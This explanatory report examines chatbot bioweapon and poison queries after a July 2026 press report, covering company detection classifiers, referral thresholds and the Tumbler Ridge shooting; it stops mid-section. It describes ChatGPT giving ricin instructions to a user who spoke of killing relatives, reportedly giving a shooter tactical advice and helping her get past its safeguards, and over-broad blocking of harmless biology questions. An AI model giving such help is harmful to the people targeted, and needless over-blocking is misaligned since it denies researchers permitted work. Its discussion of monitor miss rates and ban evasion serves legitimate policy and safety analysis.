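# Reporting chatbot bioweapon queries to the authorities: the missing legal duty after the Wall Street Journal's July 2026 report

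## What the Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026

On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, how to make biological weapons and poisons. Some received answers that experts judged to be dangerously accurate. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not notify the authorities, and no federal law in the United States required it to.

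A bioweapon query is a user's request to a chatbot for help making, obtaining or using a pathogen or poison to harm people. This covers both someone who hopes to start an epidemic and someone who wants to poison one relative. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries were about poisons, so a law on reporting such users would probably deal with planned murders more often than with planned pandemics.

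### Who asked, and for what

The fullest English retelling is Pearl's (2026) article for the technology site Gizmodo, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. The Journal's sources were current and former employees of the large AI companies, including OpenAI, as well as policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons. The Journal did not fully explain how OpenAI had detected the queries, but Pearl took it as strongly implied that they came from ordinary users and not from a safety exercise.

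Other outlets disagree about whether there were hundreds of users or hundreds of queries. Pearl counts users, as does The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. 이 (2026), in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times article *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다”*, counts queries, as does *De ChatGPT a bioataques* (2026) from the Russian state broadcaster's RT en Español. One person can send many queries, so the two figures could be far apart. Pearl places the queries in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder dates them from that summer onwards. Lenta.ru's *Нейросеть научила пользователей изготавливать оружие массового поражения* (2026) dates several requests to February 2026, which supports the longer period.

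The queries followed an upgrade to ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) describes the upgrade as "prompting a surge" in them. The upgrade may have led to more queries, but OpenAI may also have detected more of them. According to RT en Español, OpenAI states that it has monitored every query to its advanced models since April 2025. Without a count from before then, nobody can separate new demand from better detection.

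Users asked how to make toxins, how to spread pathogens through the air and how to alter the measles virus so that vaccines would no longer protect against it. One of the toxins was ricin, a poison from castor beans that international treaties ban. Lenta.ru also lists napalm, which is an incendiary and falls outside the definition of a bioweapon query. RT en Español describes a rise in questions about mass killing put not only to OpenAI's chatbot but also to Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Grok.

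### How good the answers were

OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could have followed some of the instructions. Biology and terrorism experts later reviewed the exchanges and found some of them "deadly accurate", according to unnamed people familiar with the matter.

Only some of the hundreds of users reportedly received workable instructions, but CybersecAsia's opening paragraph reads as though all of them did. 이 states that not everyone who asked a dangerous question got an answer of that standard, and that the number who did is undisclosed. The Decoder likewise writes that some users received step-by-step guides. The coverage therefore supports a claim about hundreds of requests and a much weaker claim about an unknown number of dangerous answers.

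An accurate answer is also weaker evidence of danger than it sounds. The risk to the public depends on uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI model compared with other sources. According to the coverage, the experts judged the text correct, but that doesn't establish whether a reader could have carried out the instructions or found the same material in a library. The Decoder says it is unclear whether chatbots create new risks or only make existing information easier to find. Pearl leans towards the second view, and his article's subheading suggests that reliable books are probably more dangerous for now. Hamza Chaudhry, who leads national security policy at the Future of Life Institute, a group that studies catastrophic risks from AI, is more worried. According to 이, he told the Journal that AI could help a person with biological knowledge to plan an attack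 and acquire materials, and could help a terrorist group learn from failed experiments.

Dance's New York Times investigation of April 2026, *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, had examined the same problem using transcripts from experts who tested chatbots rather than real users' queries. The Star's reprint, *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, notes that some research has found chatbots help novices with certain laboratory skills but are not particularly useful for the whole range of tasks involved in building a virus from scratch. These findings offer some reassurance about viruses but less about the Journal's cases, most of which concerned poisons.

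### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI told the Journal that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, tests their safety before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. It also said that it sends such queries to law enforcement when it judges them credible, real-world dangers. This is called a referral, in which the company chooses to pass a user's details and conversation to the police or another authority.

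OpenAI's reply and the coverage can both be true if OpenAI reviewed the accounts in question and decided that none was a credible danger. Pearl writes that the authorities "weren't notified", and The Decoder writes that OpenAI did not report any incidents. Both outlets are describing a particular set of accounts, while OpenAI described its general practice. In the coverage of its reply, OpenAI does not claim to have referred any of these users, but that is not evidence that it never refers anyone.

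The dispute is less about facts than about judgement. Suspending the hundreds of users without reporting them to the authorities looks reasonable if they were all students, novelists or people testing the safeguards. It looks much less reasonable for a user who had said they wanted to kill, and the Journal reported at least one such user.

### The change to GPT-5's risk rating

A second complaint in the Journal's article concerned a model rather than users. In June 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected some successors of the o3 model to reach the company's high level of biological risk (Fortune, 2025). The worry was "novice uplift", meaning that people with limited scientific knowledge would become able to make dangerous weapons. Heidecke was mainly concerned about threats that experts already know how to produce, and did not expect models to invent new ones at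 that stage.

GPT-5 came out that summer. According to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's report, OpenAI internally flagged it as high-risk on this ground, and employees kept finding problematic answers after the release. OpenAI still lowered the rating that autumn. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals could hinder health researchers.

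Together, these claims suggest that OpenAI lowered the rating for convenience, but they do not prove it. New test results could have justified the change, and The Decoder gives no reason for it. OpenAI's reply, as Pearl relays it, does not address the rating. The concern about refusals has some basis, since AI companies acknowledge that blocking all such content is difficult and can obstruct legitimate work. RT en Español notes that some of them offer verified organisations access to less restricted models. The downgrade is best treated as a serious allegation that rests on a single short summary.

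### What remains unknown

Besides the number of usable answers, two gaps limit what anyone can conclude from the Journal's findings. One is the users' intent. 이 writes that nobody has confirmed whether they were preparing crimes or testing the chatbot's reactions, and CybersecAsia makes the same reservation about prompts to other companies' chatbots. Intent matters for a reporting duty because, if most of the hundreds of users were testers, most reports to the police would have been about people who posed no danger.

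It is also unclear whether any of the users acted. The coverage describes no attack, arrest or attempt that followed from these conversations, but that is only mildly reassuring. OpenAI has little means of seeing what users do after they chat, and it had not told the people who could have found out.

A 35-year-old physician was arrested in a separate ricin case that is easy to confuse with the Journal's. Police in the Indian state of Gujarat accused him of trying to extract ricin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. A lead investigator told the New York Times that the man had sought advice from ChatGPT and from AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI responded that, judging by public reports, he had looked for information already accessible online. Nothing in the coverage links him to the accounts in the Journal's article.

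### The ricin request

One user in the Journal's article asked ChatGPT how to make ricin and talked about killing family members. ChatGPT gave a detailed answer. The case is a good test for any reporting rule because the user asked about a lethal substance, appeared to have human targets, and got help from the chatbot.

The outlets agree on that outline but differ on the user's remark. In the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, 김's *“부모 살해할 거야” 독극물 제조법 묻자 술술… AI의 섬뜩한 친절* (2026) dates the request to early 2026 and quotes the user as intending to use the poison to kill their parents. 이 reports that the user, while asking, remarked that the substance could be used to harm family. In the Russian tabloid Life.ru, *ChatGPT выдавал инструкции по созданию биологического оружия и опасного вируса* (2026) reports that the user declared the wish to kill only after receiving the instructions. RT en Español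 reports that the user only hinted at it.

These differences would change the case. If the remark came first, ChatGPT helped somebody who had already disclosed an intent to kill, which is a grave failure of its safeguards. If it came afterwards, ChatGPT made the more ordinary mistake of answering a question it should have refused. The order hardly matters for deciding whether to tell the police, since a reviewer who opened the whole conversation would find the remark either way. The wording matters more to that decision, because a plain statement of intent is much stronger evidence than a hint. Even the plain version, as 김 quotes it, gives a target and a means but no time.

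The two Korean accounts place the remark alongside the request. They are somewhat better evidence than a tabloid and a state broadcaster, but all four are retellings. It is unclear where the user lived, whether the threat was sincere, and whether the user ever tried to obtain any materials. The user's country affects which police force could have acted and which law applied.

### Two kinds of report

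The complaint that OpenAI "reported nothing" conflates the lack of a user report with the lack of an incident report. Both kinds of report go to an authority, but a user report covers a person and what that person asked or threatened, while an incident report covers what an AI model did or could do, whoever was using it.

In the ricin case, a user report would have given the police whatever OpenAI knew about the user's identity, along with what the user had written about their parents, so that somebody could check on the family. A regulator would have learned from an incident report that ChatGPT had told a person who talked of murder how to make a banned toxin. That report could have left out the user's name, and its purpose would have been to get the model fixed or to warn other companies whose models had the same weakness.

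A police report and an incident report can each be appropriate without the other. If ChatGPT had refused the ricin request outright, the model would have worked as intended, but there would still have been a threat against two people. If a biosecurity researcher had received the same instructions during a test, the police would have no reason to look into the researcher, but a regulator might well want to know about the model. GPT-5's risk rating also belongs with incident reports, because it concerned what the model could do for novices in general.

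The difference also affects what a new law would achieve. CybersecAsia mentions the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, which would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days. As described, the bill is about models, so a company could comply fully without giving the police the name of a user who had threatened to poison someone.

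Without incident reports from companies, the public record depends on journalists. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a log of AI incidents. Its entry on the affair, *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures*, classes it as an incident. The entry draws on press coverage and is labelled as AI-generated.

### From query to referral

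A bioweapon query can pass through several stages before the police hear of it. The model answers or refuses, and the company's monitoring software may separately flag the conversation as a possible breach of the company's rules. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, describes OpenAI as combining such software with human experts who can suspend accounts and, in extreme cases, contact law enforcement. Not every flag leads to human review, as OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* limits closer assessment to "a limited subset of cases".

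After review, the company may suspend the account, which cuts the user off from the service but does not stop anything the user may be planning elsewhere. The company decides separately whether to refer the case to the authorities, which it does only if the case meets its referral threshold. OpenAI's stated threshold is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

OpenAI suspended the hundreds of accounts in the Journal's article, including some whose users the model had failed to refuse. The cases did not reach the police because the company decided not to refer them. In June 2025 it had also suspended, but not referred, the account of a Canadian user who later carried out a school shooting. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, the company judged at the time that the account did not meet its threshold for referral. OpenAI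 has since told Canada's AI minister that it would refer that account under its revised criteria.

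## How chatbot companies detect and handle dangerous biological queries

A bioweapon query goes through two automated checks, a possible human review and a decision about the account before it can reach the police. OpenAI built the automated checks mainly to stop its models from giving dangerous help, and secondarily to find dangerous people. This explains many of the cases that don't reach the police.

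The design dates from July 2025, when OpenAI described it in the system card, or published safety document, for ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that browses websites and carries out tasks. OpenAI also activated the associated safeguards for GPT-5 as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. ChatGPT therefore already had these checks for at least part of the period the Journal covered.

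### What the checks look for

OpenAI sorts biological content into three classes, which Teran describes as a traffic-light system in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, an article for NTI. Red content is direct help with developing a bioweapon. It has no legitimate use, and the system blocks it. Yellow content could serve a scientist or an attacker, so the model usually answers only in general terms. Green content is basic scientific explanation.

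Yellow content causes most of the difficulty. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a blood-pressure drug, isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with either would look alarming to anyone who didn't know its purpose.

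OpenAI also assumed that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over weeks or months. A single dangerous answer would then matter less, because later refusals or a ban would interrupt the project. OpenAI writes in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it is less concerned about one response getting past one layer of defence. The company's most detailed scenario concerned a respiratory virus.

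This assumption is reasonable for an epidemic but weak for a poisoning. Somebody who wants to kill a relative may need only one good answer, and most of the queries in the Journal's article were about poisons. The 2025 classes also suited epidemics better than poisonings. OpenAI defined high-risk dual-use help as help with a self-replicating agent, which covers viruses and bacteria but not poisons, although a poison request could still have counted as red. By July 2026, the company's examples of restricted dual-use help included work on toxins.

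### The first check: is it about biology?

A small, fast model called a classifier reads the user's messages, the chatbot's answer and any calls the chatbot makes to outside tools, and flags anything related to biology. Only flagged content goes on to the second check.

Recall is the share of relevant content that a filter catches, and precision is the share of its catches that are relevant. OpenAI tested the 2025 classifier on machine-labeled material resembling ordinary traffic and measured 96.0% recall and 73.7% precision.

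About 4% of biological content never reached the second check, and about a quarter of what did reach it had nothing to do with biology. Checking the unrelated material uses little besides computing time. The misses are probably less serious than they sound, since most conversations contain several messages and the classifier checks each one. But the test measured whether content was about biology, not whether it was dangerous, so it can't show whether the missed 4% was mostly harmless material such as homework.

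With GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave its two larger models a tool that monitors patterns in their internal activity as they write. If these patterns suggest that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer until a separate check clears or blocks it. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI kept this tool for Astra, which it released that September.

### The second check: how dangerous is it?

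A slower reasoning model then classifies the content and blocks answers that fall in a high-risk class. OpenAI tested the 2025 version on a deliberately difficult set of borderline cases and attacks that had fooled an earlier version, all labelled by hand by biology experts. The monitor caught 83.8% of the content it was meant to catch, and 64.7% of what it flagged was flagged correctly. OpenAI says it accepted the false alarms in order to catch more dangerous content.

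These rates would differ in everyday use. Recall is probably higher on plainly worded requests than on attacks chosen because they had worked before. Precision is probably lower, because dangerous requests are rare and a monitor sees far more harmless conversations that it could flag by mistake.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports a recall of 94.8% in biology for the whole system, so the system missed about one case in nineteen. This test set was also difficult, mixing borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations that the company's investigators wanted the system to find, and synthetic examples. The rise from 83.8% to 94.8% does not show progress, because the two tests used different material and the earlier figure covers only the second check. OpenAI judges the newer reasoning monitor comparable to the one for GPT-5.5. It gives no precision figure with the 94.8%, so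 the number of false alarms is unknown.

In the same results, recall was 87.7% on users' prompts and 89.7% on the model's answers. The overall figure is presumably higher because the system has two chances to catch a conversation. If misses on prompts and answers were unrelated, only about 1.3% of cases would escape both checks. The actual share was 5.2%, which suggests that some cases are hard to recognise from either the prompt or the answer.

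### Outside tests and over-blocking

An outside test of the same model was less favourable. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tests models before release with harmless, dual-use and high-risk biological prompts. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best performers refused over 90%. Sol answered 99% of the harmless prompts.

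Part of the gap between 66% and 94.8% may arise because SecureBio used its own standard for what a model should refuse, which may differ from OpenAI's policy. SecureBio also noted that the answers Sol gave varied a lot in risk. Even so, a detection rate measured against a company's own rules cannot show whether those rules are too loose.

OpenAI reports that, on SecureBio's test, Astra let through 17.1% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, down from 33.8%. But it also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from about 1%.

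Anthropic went much further with Claude Fable 5, blocking almost all biology queries when it released the model. A less capable model answers the blocked queries instead, which the company calls a fallback. The blogger Zvi wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the range of blocked questions was sometimes "comically" broad. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for the classifier that triggers fallbacks and retrained it, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use content, but gives no detection rate.

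That 85% drop suggests that the number of flags is not a reliable measure of danger. Users were presumably asking much the same questions before and after the change, and most of the fallbacks disappeared because Anthropic had changed its criteria for flagging.

"False positive" also has a narrower meaning in Anthropic's post than it would have for the police. Anthropic uses the term for cases where the classifier flags content outside its intended scope. A toxicology student's question can fall within that scope, so flagging it counts as correct even though the student poses no danger. A company could therefore eliminate every false positive in Anthropic's sense and still report many harmless people to the police.

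### Human review

OpenAI says it may send accounts that reach a certain level of biological or chemical risk to deeper automated review and, "in certain cases", to manual review. The company looks for signs of malicious intent or patterns such as repeated attempts to get practical help that its policy forbids. In 2025 it said its human reviewers worked with experts on biological threats.

A one-off request is the most likely to be missed here because it forms no pattern. The user in the ricin case might still qualify based on intent, but only if some check detected the remark about killing family. The biological monitor classifies content by the biological help it offers, so its categories don't cover a wish to kill one's parents.

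OpenAI's separate safeguards against violence could fill this gap. It tested Astra on conversations in which typically no single message reveals harmful intent, both with and without safety context, a tool that combines warning signs from several conversations. The company reports significant gains over earlier models, but the tests measured whether the model responded safely, not whether a person ever read the conversation.

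OpenAI has described a two-day trial of the human stage in 2025. It ran traffic from its red teamers, the testers it had asked to attack the safeguards, through its enforcement process. The process put every active tester in the high-risk queue for human review, and staff banned all of their accounts.

This result is encouraging for catching persistent probing, though the testers were trying hard to extract dangerous material and would have stood out more than someone who asked once. It also shows that a ban reveals little about the person behind the account. The staff applied the rules correctly, but all of these users were working with OpenAI and posed no threat, so reporting any of them to the police over the same conversations would have been a mistake.

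Reviewers also depend on what the company has kept. Zvi notes that Fable users must accept 30 days of data retention. That is long enough to reread one alarming conversation, but reviewers would struggle to reconstruct a project that takes several months unless the company keeps flagged conversations longer.

### Restriction, suspension and return

After review, OpenAI can monitor the user more closely, block more of the model's answers, withdraw access to advanced biological capabilities, or invite the user to apply for a trusted-access scheme. In cases of higher concern, it suspends or bans the account. OpenAI also trained Astra to decline a wider range of dual-use requests when the company switches on a stricter policy for high-risk situations. The measures short of suspension suit ambiguous cases, which are probably the majority, but a user under closer monitoring can still use the chatbot.

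Suspension has a different weakness, because it applies to an account and not to a person. A suspended user can come back if the company fails to connect the new account with the old one. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in 2025, when it mentioned measures against a single person using several accounts. Its later statement on community safety says it may ban a user's other accounts and try to detect and block new ones, but gives no success rate. Keeping suspended users out will always be hard for a company that makes it easy to sign up without proof of identity, and stricter identity checks would apply to every user in order to catch a few.

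The link between account and person is even weaker when someone uses the model through another company's product. That company holds the account with OpenAI, which may not know who the product's users are. OpenAI lets such companies attach a "safety identifier" to each user's traffic so that it can act against one user without cutting off the whole product, but the identifier is optional. Even when a company provides one, OpenAI may know only that a particular user of a particular app asked something alarming, and the police would have to ask the app's owner for a name.

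### Trusted access for biologists

A virologist and a would-be attacker can send the same question, and no classifier can tell them apart from its text alone. Trusted-access schemes therefore check who the researchers are. OpenAI announced plans for one in 2025 and now runs it as Trusted Access for Biology Research. The company checks an organisation's credentials and intended use, then gives the organisation's researchers access to dual-use help that its models withhold from the public. OpenAI still blocks the highest-risk help and continues to monitor use.

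Anthropic's equivalent is the Life Sciences Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. The public gets Fable 5.1, which has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, while vetted life scientists can use Mythos 5.1, which has looser ones. The company judges that the underlying model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background to make a known weapon, which makes the vetting important. *Expanding support for scientists* adds that Anthropic is working with the US government on an access programme for research with its Mythos-class models and has enrolled the first participants.

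These schemes should make flags more informative, because once professional virologists have verified themselves through them, fewer of the remaining flags will concern people with an obvious professional reason for asking. OpenAI can also invite a flagged user to apply, which gives an honest researcher an easy way to clear up the doubt.

Not having joined a scheme proves very little, though. OpenAI's biology scheme is for organisations, so it leaves out independent researchers, students, novelists and people who are merely curious. Membership is also imperfect evidence, because a company can confirm where someone works far more easily than what they intend. When OpenAI first described its plans, Teran asked what vetting would let qualified researchers in while keeping security tight. The 2026 system cards name general steps, such as institutional verification and review of the proposed use,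 but not the standard an applicant has to meet.

### What the companies write about the police

OpenAI's system cards and Anthropic's post on Fable 5 describe in some detail what happens to a dangerous request, but they contain very little about the authorities.

| Document | Risks covered | Measures described | Telling the authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent card, July 2025 | Biological | Blocking, bans, measures against repeat accounts | "May notify relevant law enforcement" in extreme cases |
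| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 card, July 2026 | Biological, chemical, cyber | Closer monitoring, tighter blocking, restricted access, suspension, bans | Not listed among the enforcement measures |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra card, September 2026 | Biological, chemical, cyber | The same | Not listed among the enforcement measures |
| Anthropic, post on Fable 5, August 2026 | Biological | Fallback to a weaker model | Not mentioned |

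The 2025 card is the only one of the four documents that mentions reporting biological threats to the police, and it reserves the right to do so without committing to it. OpenAI's reply to the Journal sounds firmer, but it also lets the company decide which dangers are credible.

The table does not show whether OpenAI dropped referrals in 2026, whether Anthropic ever makes them, or what Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI promise. A system card explains why a company considers a model safe enough to release, and the company can describe its dealings with the police in a usage policy, a privacy policy or guidelines for law enforcement instead. Ranking the six companies would require comparing those documents as well.

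None of the four documents gives the number of referrals to the police. The most useful figure would count the cases that companies chose to refer, with biological and chemical cases listed separately. The number of government requests for user data is no substitute, because those requests come from authorities who already have a suspect or an investigation.

### Models that run on private machines

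Everything described so far depends on the company running the model on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. When people run the model on their own machines, their conversations never pass through the developer's systems. The developer therefore has no text to scan or account to suspend, and it could not report a bioweapon query even if the law required it to.

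Before releasing such a model, the developer can still train it to refuse dangerous requests or leave dangerous material out of its training data. After the release, the developer can publish an improved version but cannot withdraw the copies that people already have.

Many people use open-weight models through companies that host them online. These hosts can run the same kinds of checks as OpenAI and hold the same kinds of account information, so a reporting duty could cover them as well as developers. Only fully private use would fall outside it.

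## When OpenAI refers a user to the police

OpenAI decides for itself when to tell the police about a user. Most of what the public knows about these decisions comes from the aftermath of the Canadian school shooting, which had nothing to do with biology. Public anger that OpenAI had banned the account without reporting it to the police pushed the company to explain its referral threshold in writing.

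### The threshold in 2025

The original threshold appears in OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), an August post mostly about users in distress. A small team reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to hurt someone. If the reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI might refer the case to the police. It did not refer people who threatened only themselves, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT unusually private.

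OpenAI also required a threat to be credible before it referred a user to the police, according to a spokeswoman quoted in The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). The company said it weighed the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that needless police involvement can cause users and their families. Those concerns are fair, since a police visit to a crime novelist does some harm without preventing any violence.

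OpenAI did not define "imminent" in the post. The word ordinarily means "about to happen", which fits a user who writes that they are leaving for a school with a gun. US law may also have influenced OpenAI's choice of word, since it lets companies disclose user data in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 OpenAI's monitoring software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Over several days she had described scenarios involving gun violence. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the conversations might be a sign of real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, and OpenAI only banned the account.

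On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five children and an educator at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI began contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) two days later, according to Mother Jones (2026), an American magazine. After the police published her name, the company found that she had opened a second ChatGPT account, and it reported that account to the RCMP too.

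OpenAI set up an internal alert channel called AutoInvestigator in 2025, after a soldier who had consulted ChatGPT blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel. This monitoring system flagged Van Rootselaar in June, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a reprint from the New York Times. The failure came later, when people had read the conversations and had to decide what they meant.

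Who made that decision is in dispute. People suing OpenAI over the shooting allege that its global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled investigators who had found a credible threat. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes a statement by Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, calling the claim about the team's head, Chris Lehane, "absolutely false." Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that they set and apply the standards for referrals. Both accounts are consistent with the Journal's report that some staff wanted to call the police and more senior people declined.

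Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the killings. The local police already knew Van Rootselaar. They had visited her home several times over her mental health and had once taken guns away, which they later returned. She used other guns in the attack. One more warning might have made no difference. But OpenAI's reviewers presumably knew nothing about the visits or the guns, and an officer who received the chats could have read them with that history in mind. Judging whether a threat is credible often requires facts like these, which a chatbot company doesn't have.

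### The letter to Canada's AI minister

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI to Ottawa on 24 February. Osman (2026) reported in *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols* that he and his colleagues came away disappointed and threatened quick changes to the law. Two days later the company replied with a letter from Ann O'Leary, its vice-president of global policy.

O'Leary (2026) began with the June 2025 decision. Human reviewers had considered whether the account broke OpenAI's rules and whether it warranted a referral, and they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". The spokeswoman had spoken of a credible and imminent *risk*, which is broader, because somebody can pose a serious risk without typing out a plan. If the reviewers were looking for a plan, they would have looked for a target, a weapon and a date.

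O'Leary then wrote that the company had loosened its criteria. They now allowed for cases in which a user "may not discuss the target, means, and timing" of violence that could still be imminent. Mental health and behavioural experts had begun to help with difficult cases. She wrote that under these rules OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today.

That last statement is hard to test. OpenAI made it after the outcome was known, and it has not published the criteria in enough detail for anyone else to apply them to the account. It declined to tell Mother Jones which experts it consults or how it assesses cases under the new process.

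O'Leary wrote that the work with outside experts had begun "several months ago", which suggests that OpenAI revised its criteria before the shooting. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer questions about when it made the change. If the new criteria were in force by late 2025, then for weeks or months OpenAI held a banned account that met them. Looser criteria help only with new cases unless OpenAI also reviews the old ones.

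In the rest of the letter, OpenAI promises to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police, as the ministers had requested. This would speed up a referral once the company had decided to make one, but it would have changed nothing in June 2025, when the company decided not to. OpenAI also promises to direct distressed users to local helplines, and to work with the Canadian government on its criteria and on being more open about its reports to the police.

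OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who open new accounts had missed Van Rootselaar. O'Leary promised that the company would strengthen that system, focus on the most dangerous offenders, and periodically reassess how sensitive its automated checks for violence are. She gave no target or deadline for any of this.

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the changes "cold comfort" and argued that companies cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds. He had a point about accountability, since OpenAI wrote the old rule, judged its own case under it and then wrote the new one.

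### What changed in the wording

In April 2026 OpenAI included the revised threshold in a general policy statement. The table shows how the company has described its test over time.

| Date | Where the wording comes from | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Spokeswoman's later account of the Tumbler Ridge decision | Credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others | Ban, no referral |
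| August 2025 | Post on users in distress | Imminent threat of serious physical harm to others | OpenAI "may refer" |
| February 2026 | O'Leary's letter | Potential risk of imminent violence, even if the user mentions no target, means or timing | OpenAI "would refer" the June 2025 account |
| April 2026 | Policy statement on community safety | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others, with the same flexibility | "We notify law enforcement" |

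The April wording is firmer, because "notify" has replaced "may refer", and broader, because "serious physical" has been removed. OpenAI might not have intended much by either change. The larger change is that reviewers can now infer that violence is imminent from a conversation in which the user never mentions a date. They still have to conclude that it is "imminent", a word that appears in every row of the table.

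The Next Web (2026) noted that all of OpenAI's changes were voluntary and that Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats. OpenAI could therefore tighten the threshold again without breaking any such law.

### Later promises and the reports of autumn 2026

According to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI Faces Pressure After Canadian Shooting* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed in March 2026 to review past cases that the company had flagged and to bring Canadian experts in privacy, mental health and policing into its decisions. This went further than O'Leary's letter, which had not included a review of past cases. In April Altman apologised to the people of Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police. Giansante complained in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that by late May the company had still not published a plan for meeting its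 commitments.

In September, Mother Jones published what it described as Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT. The Canadian Press summarised the article in *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026). OpenAI had reportedly closed her first account because she asked for advice on mass killings at a real, famous shopping mall. On her second account, ChatGPT reportedly gave her tactical advice and helped her get around its safeguards. Another article in November described the chatbot praising an ammunition device she had 3D-printed and later suggesting improvements.

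If the detail about the mall is right, OpenAI's explanation looks weaker. O'Leary had stressed that users might not discuss a target, a means or a time, but this user had apparently discussed a target and a means, and left out only the time. The exchange may still have read like fiction. She attacked somewhere other than the mall, but that would hardly have mattered to a referral, because the police would have gone to see her.

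The second account matters even more, because no referral threshold, however loose, can help with conversations that nobody reviews. She kept using ChatGPT through that account after the ban, and OpenAI says it learned of the account only after the shooting.

These reports need some caution because Mother Jones did not disclose its sources in September and relied on unnamed ones in November, and its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI did not respond to The Canadian Press about the September article. The chat logs may soon provide better evidence. On 3 December 2026 a US judge ordered their release on 8 December, except for those about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had fought to keep the logs sealed. It is also challenging an order from British Columbia's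 privacy commissioner to produce documents related to the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney responded to the September article by saying that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn. Karadeglija (2026) wrote in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* that it was unclear whether he meant the government's existing digital safety bill.

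### The ricin request under both thresholds

The ricin case closely resembles Tumbler Ridge. In the plainest version of the ricin case, the user named a target (their parents) and a means, but no time.

OpenAI would probably not have referred this user under the 2025 threshold. The company's leaders had declined to refer Van Rootselaar, who, according to the September account, had also named a target and a means. A reviewer who applied the threshold loosely might still have reasoned that someone with both a recipe and access to the victims could act within days.

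Under the revised threshold, the missing date is no longer an obstacle to a referral, and the case for one is strong because the user had named two people and ChatGPT had supplied a detailed answer. If OpenAI would now refer the June 2025 account, it would presumably refer this one too, unless it had reason to think the threat was a joke or a test. If the user only hinted at harming family, as one outlet reported, the case is less clear, and would be the sort of difficult case that O'Leary said outside experts now help to assess.

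One outlet dated the request to early 2026. OpenAI had probably loosened its referral criteria by then, yet coverage of the Journal's article describes all these accounts as suspended but not reported. Perhaps a reviewer read the remark and did not believe it, or perhaps no reviewer read it because the biological checks screen for dangerous science rather than family quarrels. OpenAI has not said which. A lower referral threshold would help if the reviewer was sceptical, but not if the remark went unread.

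### A pathogen with no victim and no date

A user might ask over several weeks how to grow a dangerous pathogen and make it spread, without ever mentioning a victim or a date. The requests for a vaccine-resistant measles virus described in the Journal's article may have looked something like this.

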